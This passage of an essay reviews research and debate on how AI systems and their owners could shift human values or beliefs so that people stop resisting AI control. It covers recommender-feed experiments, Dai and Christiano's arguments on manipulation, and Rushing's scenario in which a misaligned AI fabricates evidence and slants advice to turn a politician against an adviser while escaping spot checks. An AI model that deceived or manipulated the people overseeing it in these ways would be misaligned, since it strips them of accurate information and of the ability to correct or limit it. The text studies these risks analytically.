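*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studied how users can affect the model in the same feedback loop. Developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user ratings, and OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about flattery had drawn attention to the risks. The paper found that people who could only rate answers could use a small amount of malicious feedback to make a model give false information to its other users. A few users can therefore influence many others through the model, although in this case they spread false beliefs rather than values.

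Other researchers have studied the effects of competition and personalization. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences, and *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) covers how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at users' vulnerabilities. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends tailoring models to individuals, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards what is commercially or politically useful, then appears to be serving their wishes. Williams and colleagues had pointed out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Tailoring a model to individual users removes this protection.

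*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population with personal assistants. Each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and pulls the user's actual values towards it. Experience pulls those values towards the ones that would serve the user best in present conditions, and friends and chance also affect them.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one of a user's values, V, lies on a scale from 0 to 1. V and the assistant's estimate of it both start at 0, but conditions now call for 1. At each step, experience moves V by 10 percent of its distance from 1, and the assistant moves V by 40 percent of its distance from the estimate. If the estimate never changes, V settles at 0.2, where 0.1 × (1 − V) equals 0.4 × V. If the assistant keeps updating its estimate, V eventually reaches 1, but more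 slowly than it would without the assistant.

This is the same lock-in, but across a society. If AI became more dangerous, people with such assistants might be slow to want limits on it, even though nobody had persuaded them against it. The model also contains what Tomašev and colleagues call trust traps, in which people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, and keep doing so after both they and the assistant have lost touch with changing conditions.

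Tomašev and colleagues recommend assistants that adapt faster. Faster adaptation helps prevent lock-in, but it also brings the assistant closer to scoring by users' current values, which could reward it for changing those values. Their model could not show this danger because its assistants follow a fixed rule and gain nothing from changing what users value.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that there may be no untouched preferences to protect, since people form them partly through the tools they use. They think developers should govern how, and how strongly, an AI influences the preferences people form. They also separate preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. This distinction is useful for judging studies of real feeds, which have found more change in the shallower layers than in the deeper ones.

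### What real feeds have changed

In the best-known experiments, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. These users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or political ads, or showed less content from like-minded sources, also found no detectable effect on attitudes or polarization.

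However, if an algorithm has already had a lasting effect on people, switching it off won't reveal that effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested switching the algorithm on as well as off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the algorithmic feed was a change for those of them assigned to it.

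Among these people, switching the algorithm on moved an overall index of their political opinions 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching it off for the others had no comparable effect. The algorithm had promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following these activists after it was switched off, which may also explain some of the earlier null results.

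In *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), one of the researchers told PsyPost that such effects are small by conventional standards but appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used algorithmic feeds for years. The study's figures give little sign that the effects grow with longer use. After seven weeks, 40.9 percent of the people newly moved to the algorithm held a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 41.0 percent of long-standing users who stayed on it. For the Trump investigations, the figures were 25.2 and 23.4 percent. The comparison is rough because the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, but it suggests a quick shift that levels off rather than a steady drift.

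The shift was also shallow, in that the algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted. That is possible, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

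Researchers can deliberately change how people feel about political opponents. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed how prominently hostile political posts appeared to 1,256 X users for ten days. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Five alternative rankings favoured posts that were constructive, informative or likely to appeal to both parties. Together they narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. This effect is small, but the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year over recent decades. The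 rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a feed that makes people less hostile does not always reduce the time they spend on it.

People may also fail to notice what is influencing them. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment in which researchers assigned people to follow particular creators. Some participants moved left on policy even though they did not see the creators' content as political. This weakens the hope that people will become wary whenever someone is changing their views, although the experiment did not test a recommender.

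These experiments show that feeds can change some opinions and feelings, usually by a little. They did not test whether a platform's algorithm changes people because changed people are more profitable. On X, engagement and conservative opinions both rose, but the kind of posts the algorithm promoted is enough to explain the change in opinion. A direct test would randomly assign people to systems that plan over shorter or longer periods, then score the results by the values each person had at the start, as the 2022 simulation did. To be relevant to the will to resist, the test would also have to measure whether people still wanted limits on AI.

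## Deliberate attempts by AI systems and their owners to change values

The dangers described so far can arise without anyone intending to change people's values, but Dai's December 2018 posts also raised the danger of deliberate manipulation. Dai expected a world with many AI systems, some misaligned and others working faithfully for different owners. Owners and misaligned systems could then each gain by shifting other people's values in directions useful to themselves.

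Manipulating a rival's values could benefit an AI system's owner even if it did more harm than good overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner who manipulates a rival gains 3 points and the rival loses 5. If neither manipulates, both score 0, and if both do, each scores −2. If only one does, that owner scores 3 and the other scores −5. Each owner therefore does better by manipulating, whatever the other does, although both would score higher if neither did than if both did.

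Well-meaning people can also be tempted to manipulate others' values. Dai would not want to corrupt people whose moral outlook is similar to Dai's own, but might accept manipulating someone whose values were very likely wrong, such as a person who only wants to maximize the glory of their god. Dai would be more willing if that person was also attempting manipulation.

The sceptic who rated misalignment about 100 times as dangerous as persuasion doubted that people would choose to fight over values, since they might prefer to retire in luxury to small, closed communities. Some people surely would, but a few manipulators can threaten everyone they can reach, and AI may make manipulation very cheap. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) describes the concern that governments and firms will be able to manipulate beliefs on a new scale at virtually no cost. It adds that researchers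 still lack a complete theory of why persuasion takes people so much work, which makes it hard to predict how far the cost will fall.

### Why manipulation may be easier than defence

Dai claims that attackers have a built-in advantage, partly because a developer can easily score an AI's attempts at manipulation. The developer can check whether the target accepts the desired value and whether they have started to act in ways that benefit the manipulator. The AI can then try thousands of messages, keep the ones that work and improve on them.

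It is much less clear how to measure whether a defence against manipulation works. Suppose a woman stops eating meat after reading a long message from a friend. She may have learned something important about farms, or the friend's AI may have picked the pictures and phrases most likely to upset her. Her change of mind looks the same in both cases, and the message might contain nothing false in either. AI tools that screen messages would need another way to tell useful information from manipulation, and Dai did not see what that would be.

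She could avoid the problem by refusing all outside contact. That would have to include other people, because she couldn't know which of them were passing on what somebody's AI had told them. Dai thought this would badly harm a person's moral development.

The manipulator's advantage is greatest when success can be measured quickly. It takes a minute to find out whether someone will tick a different answer on a survey, but months to find out whether they have changed what they care about. An AI that learns from survey answers might become very good at producing agreement that fades within a week. A manipulator who only wants a vote or a donation succeeds as soon as they get it, even if the person's values never change. Dai's point is therefore better evidence that AI will learn to get people to do things than that it will learn to change their values permanently.

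### The advantage of simple values

Dai expected misaligned AI systems with simple goals to be much better at changing others' values and protecting their own than people who have many conflicting values and suspect that they are wrong about some of them. Dai expected the same of people who are sure what they value and can state it in a sentence.

A man who cares only about how technologically advanced the world becomes, and sees no need for further moral development, can tell his AI to block any message that might change his values. By his own standards, he loses nothing. Someone who hopes to understand morality better cannot do this without risk, because a blocked message might have corrected a mistake.

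Even slow persuasion adds up if it works in only one direction. Suppose half of a population has closed itself off to argument and the other half remains open. If 2 percent of those still open join the closed group each year and nobody leaves it, the open group will shrink by about half in 35 years.

The sceptic thought that few people would close themselves off so completely, because people often adopt a cause to gain status among their friends, and the causes that bring status change. Anyone who had locked in atheism, for example, would be worse off once status came from anti-racism instead. Dai answered that most people do not plan that far ahead. If a few members of a group win admiration by having AI strengthen their faith or loyalty, others will copy them to avoid falling behind. In Dai's view, competition for status would then stop people's values from changing with fashion.

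Another commenter asked why Dai singled out values when competing AI systems could do many kinds of harm, such as starting an arms race. Dai replied that AI systems might solve the general problem of harmful competition by cooperating, perhaps by merging in a way that each side could verify. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect how much power each side had beforehand. If people with simple values had already won over many of the others, the agreement would preserve their gains. The commenter thought it was more important to avoid such a contest.

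### The strategy-stealing assumption

A natural reply to Dai is that anyone can use the same methods. If one AI can persuade people to adopt a strange goal, other AI systems can persuade them to keep their old ones, and the efforts might roughly cancel out. Christiano stated a general version of this idea precisely and then looked for ways it fails.

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark never hurts the player who owns it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, ignore it, and then follow the same strategy as if going second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

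Christiano applied the idea to the long-run future, using an argument he took from the researcher Jessica Taylor. In this argument, misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and 99 groups of people control 1 percent each. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, all 100 parties are in the same position, so each can expect to end up with 1 percent of the total and people as a whole can expect to keep 99 percent.

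The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence needs to be flexible, meaning that they can decide later what to use it for, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

Many strategies are easy to match. If a misaligned AI makes money by running a business, an aligned one can run a similar business and give its owner the profits. It doesn't need to spy on the misaligned AI, because it can look for good strategies in the same way. However, some strategies work only for the larger side. A group that favours working with people who share its values gains more if those values are common, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but not the reverse.

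Dai doubted that an AI could follow its user's wishes and still match a rival's long-term planning. Christiano argued that if the user expected the resources rivals were gathering to be more useful, the AI could gather those too. He said that as long as both user and AI understood this, they should do no worse than a misaligned rival. Dai answered that someone playing chess against a much stronger program may see that it is getting the better position, but can do nothing about it except hand over every move to a program of their own.

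### Two ways persuasion breaks the symmetry

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, two of which concern persuasion. Under the heading "Persuasion as fragility", he considered an AI that pursues "whatever Paul wants". An attacker can take over everything this AI controls by changing what Paul wants. The attacker doesn't need to hack the AI or harm Paul, and the AI will keep working as its designers intended. Nobody can redirect an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips in this way, because its goal doesn't depend on what any person wants.

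Paul could protect himself by talking to people only under tightly controlled conditions. Christiano thought that people might be happy to isolate themselves physically from something dangerous, such as an engineered plague, but would lose far more by cutting themselves off from one another. If they are unwilling to do that, the weakness remains.

"Asymmetric persuasion", the worry that Christiano credited to Dai, would be a problem even if everyone's AI were perfectly secure. It may be easier to convince people of a simple ideology, such as "maximize the complexity of the universe", than of subtle and complicated values. People with subtle values could then win fewer converts even if they spent just as much on persuasion.

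In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden sorted the eleven failures by cause. He attributed these two partly to people wanting things besides influence, including staying in touch with the rest of the world without going insane. Asymmetric persuasion also arises because some goals are easier to argue for than others. This matters whenever people's support is worth having, so protecting Paul would not be enough to stop one ideology from winning everyone else over.

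Moral scruples could also upset the balance, because people who think manipulation is wrong may refuse to use it even if they could do it as well as anyone. Christiano noted that an agent without such scruples could gain an advantage unless the majority agreed to stop it. This handicap falls on the people who care most about leaving others' values alone, though it looks small in the symmetrical argument.

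### How much the failures matter

Christiano thought misaligned AI, rather than persuasion, was the most important way for the assumption to fail, because people who cannot build aligned AI cannot use AI to gain influence for themselves. Of the two persuasion failures, he thought asymmetric persuasion was more important, because it could matter before AI becomes very powerful.

Christiano had mixed feelings even about that. Arguments have always changed people's values, as has the replacement of one generation by the next, and he endorsed some of these changes. But if someone had a computer search through enormous numbers of possible arguments and it found one that could make a person want to maximize the complexity of the future, he would not conclude that the change was probably fine.

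Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to act on while looking into its failures. Of the 23 readers who put a probability on this conclusion, only four went above 50 percent, and the median was 28 percent. These readers were volunteers on a web forum, and they judged all eleven failures together, so their answers are weak evidence about persuasion in particular.

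Christiano's point that a majority can stop a minority works well against rivals who build factories or earn money. It works less well against persuasion, because the majority has to stay united long enough to act. In the comments, Christiano was particularly worried that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano later hoped that AI systems could compete on people's behalf while people worked out what they wanted. Persuasion makes this hard because it is part of both deliberation and competition. People need to hear from others to form good views, but everyone they hear from has a reason to mislead them. Christiano guessed that the future would lose 10 percent of its potential value because people failed to reach good conclusions that the wisest people alive could have reached,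 and another 10 percent because of harder failures. Dai replied that he thought the total was easily more than 50 percent.

These guesses cover every kind of bad collective thinking, including honest mistakes, so the share due to manipulation must be smaller. They differ largely because Dai and Christiano disagreed about whether people eventually recover from bad ideas. Dai thought standards of reasoning were getting worse, and described failing to talk several close acquaintances out of believing that the 2020 US election was stolen. Christiano saw little evidence that such declines become permanent, and worried more that AI would let people make a bad view impossible to revise. Even so, Christiano rated the whole problem as comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

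### A trusted adviser who is occasionally wrong on purpose

The contests that Dai and Christiano describe are large and visible, at least to the AI systems taking part. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, published by Cody Rushing in early 2026, describes a less visible way to change values. In its scenario, a busy politician relies on an AI that is usually right. The politician once ignored the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and learned to listen to it after the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

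Now the AI tries to make the politician distrust a longtime human adviser. Over a month, it says the adviser is secretly undermining the politician, and other evidence seems to support this. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank publishes charts that make the adviser's record look poor, and angry emails arrive about an issue the adviser said to ignore. The AI fabricated the charts and some of the emails. When the politician asks it for evidence on the other side, it supplies the weakest it can find.

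The politician has little reason to check this claim more carefully than the many surprising claims that turned out to be true. Suppose the AI gives 1,000 pieces of advice a year, five are slanted, and the politician's staff check 2 percent at random. The chance that they miss all five is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90 percent. Checking also fails if the sources aren't independent. In Rushing's story, six separate sources all lead back to the same AI.

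A rival AI could expose the deception if its goals favored doing so and it could detect what was happening. Rushing doubts that either condition would usually hold, and thinks even an open dispute between two AI systems might not help. The politician could dismiss the deception as an ordinary error, or switch to trusting the other system just as completely. A politician who stopped trusting AI altogether might lose ground to competitors who still trusted it.

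The story assumes that the AI systems are far more capable than people, that they may work together, and that nobody has taken precautions. By the end, the politician holds a false belief about a colleague but may have the same values as before. That belief could still weaken resistance to AI, for example if the discredited adviser was the one urging limits on it. One reader of the post imagined something closer to value corruption, in which an AI picks a topic and, three months later, a person feels warmly about it and resents anyone who disagrees.

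Another reader objected that leaders have always depended on advisers they could not fully check. Technical experts often exaggerate the threats their own field studies, and many have political biases. Politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but this has not destroyed democracies, and the reader expected AI advisers to cause trouble on a similar scale. The reader also asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that human advisers could not. Rushing had no single example, but suggested that many small decisions could together be disastrous.

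The objector said this reassurance would fail if events became so strange that leaders had to defer to their advisers on a massive scale. This could happen if leaders no longer understood the issues, even with help from advisers who argued against each other, and if the simple default choices had become catastrophic. Rushing thought that very capable AI would make these conditions more likely. A human adviser can seldom influence many other decision-makers, and leaders have usually done the important thinking themselves. But an AI could also advise a leader's colleagues and summarize the documents and conversations the leader would use to judge its advice.

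The objector agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to AI at that level, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. People would follow the AI because it was competent, and the task would be to build AI advisers that deserve to be followed. This is a fair criticism of the word, but the danger remains. For less capable systems the objection seems right, as long as leaders keep advisers who disagree and who understand the issue. A reader raised a British case that fits this. Police banned Israeli fans from a football match partly because of a previous visit by their team that an AI had made up. Nobody caught the mistake before the decision, but others found it afterwards.

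The objector also expected AI developers to control what their systems say about the biggest issues, such as whether AI is misaligned or conscious. That would limit what a misaligned AI could do, but the developers could still slant the advice themselves. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that controlling the leading chatbots would give any power-seeking group vast leverage, even if the chatbots were only slightly more persuasive than humans.

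### Spreading values without taking power

An AI with unusual values might not need to deceive anyone. People's tastes and customs change all the time, and a clever, eloquent and tireless AI could try to change them. Katja Grace pointed out in *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024) that writers on AI often imagine a system that instead hides its aims until it can seize control of the world.

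Grace imagined an AI that wants things to have red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag with that pattern and attach it to a popular cause, or introduce a new emoji or slang word. If it talked to billions of people every day, it could recommend the pattern openly, treat its appeal as obvious, or imply that elites admired it.

Grace thought that such methods would often serve an AI better than waiting for a chance to take over. An AI with a 1 in 500 chance of controlling the whole future would get 0.2 percent of it on average, while one that reliably wins 1 percent of the world's influence might get about 1 percent. A small share could disappear in later conflicts, but it could also grow. Grace acknowledged that the comparison works only if the AI would be satisfied with changing what people happen to want or make. A reader added that a few red stripes would do little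 harm, but an AI that wanted people to spend all their time making them would be a serious problem.

Some such campaigns would not corrupt values. Someone who knows that an AI is promoting a pattern and comes to like it anyway may have no objection to the process. But many people would object if they understood that the AI had persuaded them by pretending that people they admired already liked the pattern. Grace was unsure whether a gradual change would be bad, since people might enjoy communicating with symbols that also pleased an AI. Grace also warned, however, that at worst people could lose nearly everything they value well before any AI could take over the world.

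Open campaigns would be easier to notice than secret ones. One commenter imagined an early system being caught influencing millions of customers, which would warn people in time to act. Another expected developers to retrain or replace any AI that showed unwanted motives, so an AI that openly promoted strange values would not last long. But the same commenter thought this training might teach systems to influence people's values in less noticeable ways.

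## Changed values and false reassurance

Rushing's politician turned against an adviser because of a false belief, without any change in values, and whole populations could accept AI control in the same way. Under false reassurance, people think things are going well and would object if they knew otherwise. People whose values have changed know what is happening and do not mind. Under resignation, people know and object, but think resistance is useless.

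| | Knows how things stand | Mistaken about how things stand |
|---|---|---|
| **Still cares whether people keep control** | Resists, or is resigned | False reassurance |
| **No longer cares** | Changed values | Changed values, hidden by a false belief |

Some people who are mistaken about what an AI is doing would not mind if they knew. Until they learn the truth, they look exactly like people who have been falsely reassured. Resignation also depends on a belief about what resistance could achieve, which can be false even if the person is right about everything the AI is doing.

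### Two citizens and one vote

Suppose a country votes on whether to give up the power to shut down the AI that runs its water, electricity and hospitals. Ministers argue that a mistaken shutdown would kill patients. Ruth and Tomas vote to give the power up, although ten years earlier they both signed a petition to keep it. Before the result takes effect, an auditor tells them all the facts, including that the AI has been overruling doctors about who gets intensive care and that it writes the reports hospital inspectors rely on.

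Ruth changes her vote because she had thought doctors were making those decisions, and she still wants them to. Tomas checks the audit, finds it accurate and votes as before. He no longer sees why it matters who decides, as long as the wards run well.

An investigator can discover Ruth's mistake by comparing the official reports with what happens on the wards, without knowing anything about Ruth. Nothing on the wards shows what happened to Tomas, so the investigator would need to know what he used to care about, what changed it, and whether he would have refused that process at the time. The petition is some evidence of his old values, but he may have signed it to please a friend. He may also have changed his mind for reasons he would have welcomed, such as years of watching human managers make worse decisions.

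Surveys could measure the two effects across a population. Suppose pollsters tell the full truth to a random half of voters, and 45 percent of that half would give up the power, compared with 70 percent of the other half. False beliefs then account for 25 points of support. The remaining 45 points include people who never cared about control, people who stopped caring, and people who did not believe the pollsters. If only 20 percent of voters told the same facts ten years earlier would have given up the power, informed support has risen by 25 points. But the surveys could not show how much of that rise came from value corruption, how much from honest learning, and how much from older voters dying.

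Ruth can change her mind in an afternoon, but if the audit appears a year after the vote, the country will already have lost the power she wants to keep, and her objection will come too late to recover it. False reassurance can therefore have permanent effects on a country even when the people it misled can easily correct their beliefs. Tomas, whose values have changed, sees nothing to reverse. Trying to restore his old values without his consent might itself be manipulation, so the main remedy has to come earlier, while he would still object to what is changing him. Afterwards, people can only argue with him honestly and accept that he may not be convinced.

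For Ruth, the remedy is evidence, which often does correct false beliefs. For *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers studied people who had become less sure of a conspiracy theory after talking to an AI, and asked them what they had found persuasive. Of the 584 people whose answers were analysed, most cited facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own reasons for believing the theory, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People do not always know what persuaded them, but earlier work cited in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) also suggests that the evidence mattered. When researchers told the AI to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, its effect on their beliefs disappeared.

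As that paper's title indicates, such conversations do not make people better at telling true claims from false ones. Ruth would need a new correction for each new falsehood, might have to get it from another AI, and would then have to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight ways of persuading people and found no significant correlation between how much each changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. Eight methods are too few to rule out a connection, but the audit might restore Ruth's wish for limits without making her ready to act on it.

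### When nobody can see the problem

Ruth is lucky to have an auditor who understands what is wrong. *What failure looks like*, a 2019 forum post by Christiano, is the main source for the idea of false reassurance. Part I describes a world in which perhaps nobody can understand what is wrong.

Christiano starts from Dai's point that success at persuading people is easier to measure than success at helping them find the truth. Trial and error can show which messages make Bob vote for Alice, but it cannot help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try far more strategies than people can.

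Institutions then pursue measurable substitutes for what people care about, and over time these substitutes match it less well. Police forces reduce complaints and make citizens feel safer, but eventually they do so by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors in increasingly profitable companies try to use their money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Legislators pass laws that seem to solve real problems, while the public gets worse at noticing those problems.

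For a while, people notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually choosing measures becomes too complicated for them, so they hand it to systems that also learn by trial and error from something easy to measure. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but their campaigns for reform are poorly aimed. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether things are going well, because for a time everyone is getting richer. Most people may never agree that humans have lost control.

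In the discussion below the post, Christiano explained why more careful training might not help. He thought developers could probably build AI systems that take only actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. Such systems would not kill people. But once things had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine, and people could not see the deeper problem without understanding facts beyond human comprehension. Telling them the truth would not help unless someone could put it in a form they understood.

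One commenter expected that people would, by default, solve this problem by using capable AI to improve their own reasoning. Another thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, so the state Christiano described would not last. These replies are persuasive if people can tell which systems improve their reasoning and which only make them feel wiser. But that difference is also hard to measure, and a system trained on people's approval might appear to improve their reasoning while only making them feel wiser.

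A third commenter said that human organizations already pursue goals that are easy to measure, and saw no clear reason why AI would make this worse. Christiano answered that machine learning is largely a matter of trying many things and doing more of what works. He agreed that AI need not always be like this, and thought it most likely that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Readers also disagreed about whether such a world would end in a takeover by force, but the false reassurance would come before any takeover.

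### Telling the two apart in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, drew a similar distinction and looked for it in real use. They imagined someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might give this person the false belief that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure them into thinking that economic needs should override environmental protection, a value judgment that is not their own. Or it might draft a public comment for them that does not say what they think, so that they act against their values while their beliefs and values stay the same.

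The researchers used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. In about 720 conversations (0.048 percent), they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in about 270 (0.018 percent), they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. They found no case in which a user had clearly made a value judgment that was not their own.

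This is less reassuring than it looks, because the method relied on signs such as regret, as when some users came back and said that a message the AI had written "wasn't me". Someone whose values have changed has nothing to regret, so the method could find people like Ruth after they learned the truth but would usually miss people like Tomas. The study also found that users systematically handed their moral judgments to the AI in 0.01% to 0.1% of conversations. This gives the AI an opportunity to change their values, but it isn't evidence that the AI did so.

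Experiments can better isolate changes in values by using moral questions with fixed facts, because a new answer is then less likely to reflect a new factual belief. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave 124 people 20 dilemmas about whether a harmful act was appropriate. In the standard version of their scoring method, some harms produce the best overall result and others do not. If a person rejects a share p of the first kind and a share q of the second, their score for caring about consequences is q − p, and their score for caring about moral rules is p / (1 − (q − p)). Someone who rejects 50 percent of the first kind and 90 percent of the second scores 0.4 for consequences and about 0.83 for rules.

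A week later, participants discussed every dilemma with a chatbot that argued either from rules or from consequences. The two groups then differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rules score and 0.98 on the consequences score, in the directions their chatbots had argued. After two more weeks, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Participants may have been partly recalling their earlier conclusions, because the last test repeated the dilemmas they had discussed. In a second experiment, however, the shifts carried over to judgments about social and political policies.

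Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. When people had judged an act harshly, a chatbot argued for leniency, and their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8 two weeks later. When they had judged it mildly, the chatbot argued the other way, and the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat a test, so these shifts could have happened without the chatbot, but the researchers reported that further checks ruled this explanation out.

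Despite the paper's title, these were judgments of particular acts, and views about how severely to punish those acts changed little and inconsistently. Someone can come to see one unfair promotion as less serious and still care just as much about fairness.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly, with a questionnaire about goals that people pursue across many situations. Their 200 participants advised strangers on real dilemmas. Before advising on one of them, some participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told not to recommend anything, and the rest read a fixed text written by AI. Those who talked to a chatbot gave personal interests more weight relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared after the next dilemma,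 which everyone handled without AI. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the difference.

Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values that are active during a judgment from a person's broader priorities, which usually change over years. Their result is consistent with a temporary change in what people had in mind. It cannot show that lasting values resist deliberate persuasion, because the chatbots were not trying to persuade anyone. None of these experiments tested whether people still wanted control over AI, so they show that conversation can change moral judgments but not that it can produce someone like Tomas.

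### People who object but give up

People today are more often resigned to AI than indifferent to it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an August 2026 survey in which 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Nearly half of daily users were worried about it, so regular use has not removed the concern. But Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that most Americans feel they have little or no control over the use of AI in their own lives.

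Some people explain why they have given up. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) analysed discussions of medical AI and found a "resigned" attitude among some contributors, who saw its spread as inevitable and thought more about adapting to it than about reducing its risks. One wrote that "big pharma, big government, big financiers" would decide the matter. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* described a poll of more than 1,700 readers in which 46 percent wanted AI development to stop now. Its headline reported a belief that it was too late. These readers chose to take part, so the poll does not show how common this attitude is.

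Lawmakers hear similar claims. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where most witnesses represented the technology industry. Leach found that accounts of AI's future made some forms of regulation seem infeasible or even anti-American. People can discourage one another in this way without an AI persuading anyone.

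Public mood can also turn against AI. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) contrasts talk of inevitability with a growing backlash, and describes a crowd booing a graduation speaker who called AI the next industrial revolution. This anger suggests that people still care, though it does not prove that they expect to win.

A resigned person already knows the facts about the AI, so repeating them will not help, and more bad news may discourage them further. They need evidence that resistance can work, such as a case where a regulator succeeded in taking a system offline. But if people have lost the power to shut the AI down, the resigned person is right to believe that it can't be stopped.

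### How one state leads to another

If the auditor had come 15 years later, Ruth might have reacted as Tomas did. Someone who believes that doctors are in charge has no reason to attend hearings, read inspection reports or teach her children why oversight matters. She builds her life around a service that seems to work, and eventually she may care little about human control. That would be value corruption if, at the start, she would have refused to let false reports shape what she cared about. Christiano hints at this step in his post, where lawmaking systems tell people convincing stories about what is important as well as where the world is going.

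No experiment has followed people for long enough to test whether AI could change their values so that they no longer want to resist it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's immediate effect on political attitudes remained a month later. But a system that people consult every day can keep renewing the effect.

Changed values can also produce false beliefs, because people rarely check on things they do not care about. Tomas has no reason to pay for audits. If enough voters agree with him, parliament may close the audit office. Ruth would then lose her only way of learning the truth and could remain falsely reassured.

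Resigned people may also come to want less. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people adjust to fit what they think they can get. A woman who has given up on controlling AI may find it less painful to decide that control was never important. If she later learns that resistance was possible all along, she may no longer want to resist.

### Which route needs less from the AI

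False reassurance probably takes less persuasion than changing someone's values, at least at first. An AI that wants Ruth's vote can leave her concern for human control alone and tell her that voting yes will protect that control. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that an AI could often do this without an outright lie, by emphasizing some evidence and leaving out the rest. It could also fit its claims to what each person already believes.

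Working with people's existing values also seems easier than working against them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), slightly conservative participants became more favourable to defence spending after a chatbot appealed to economic stability and national strength. Messages that clashed with people's values could backfire. This was a short test on one policy, but it suggests that Ruth would resist an AI that tried to make her stop caring about control, but not one that reassured her.

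False reassurance works only while the truth stays hidden, and those who know it may talk or the people being deceived may notice. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that the truth gets out, the chance of keeping it hidden is about 77 percent over 5 years but only 8 percent over 50. Changed values need no concealment, because the people who hold them would not object to the truth. False reassurance is therefore the greater danger if people could give up their power over AI within a few years, while changed values matter more if people keep that power for generations.

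This also makes evidence that values are hard to change less reassuring. Such evidence counts directly against the argument's first premise, but Ruth's vote did not depend on that premise. She still wanted people to have the power to shut down the AI when she voted to give it up.

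## What persuasion experiments have measured

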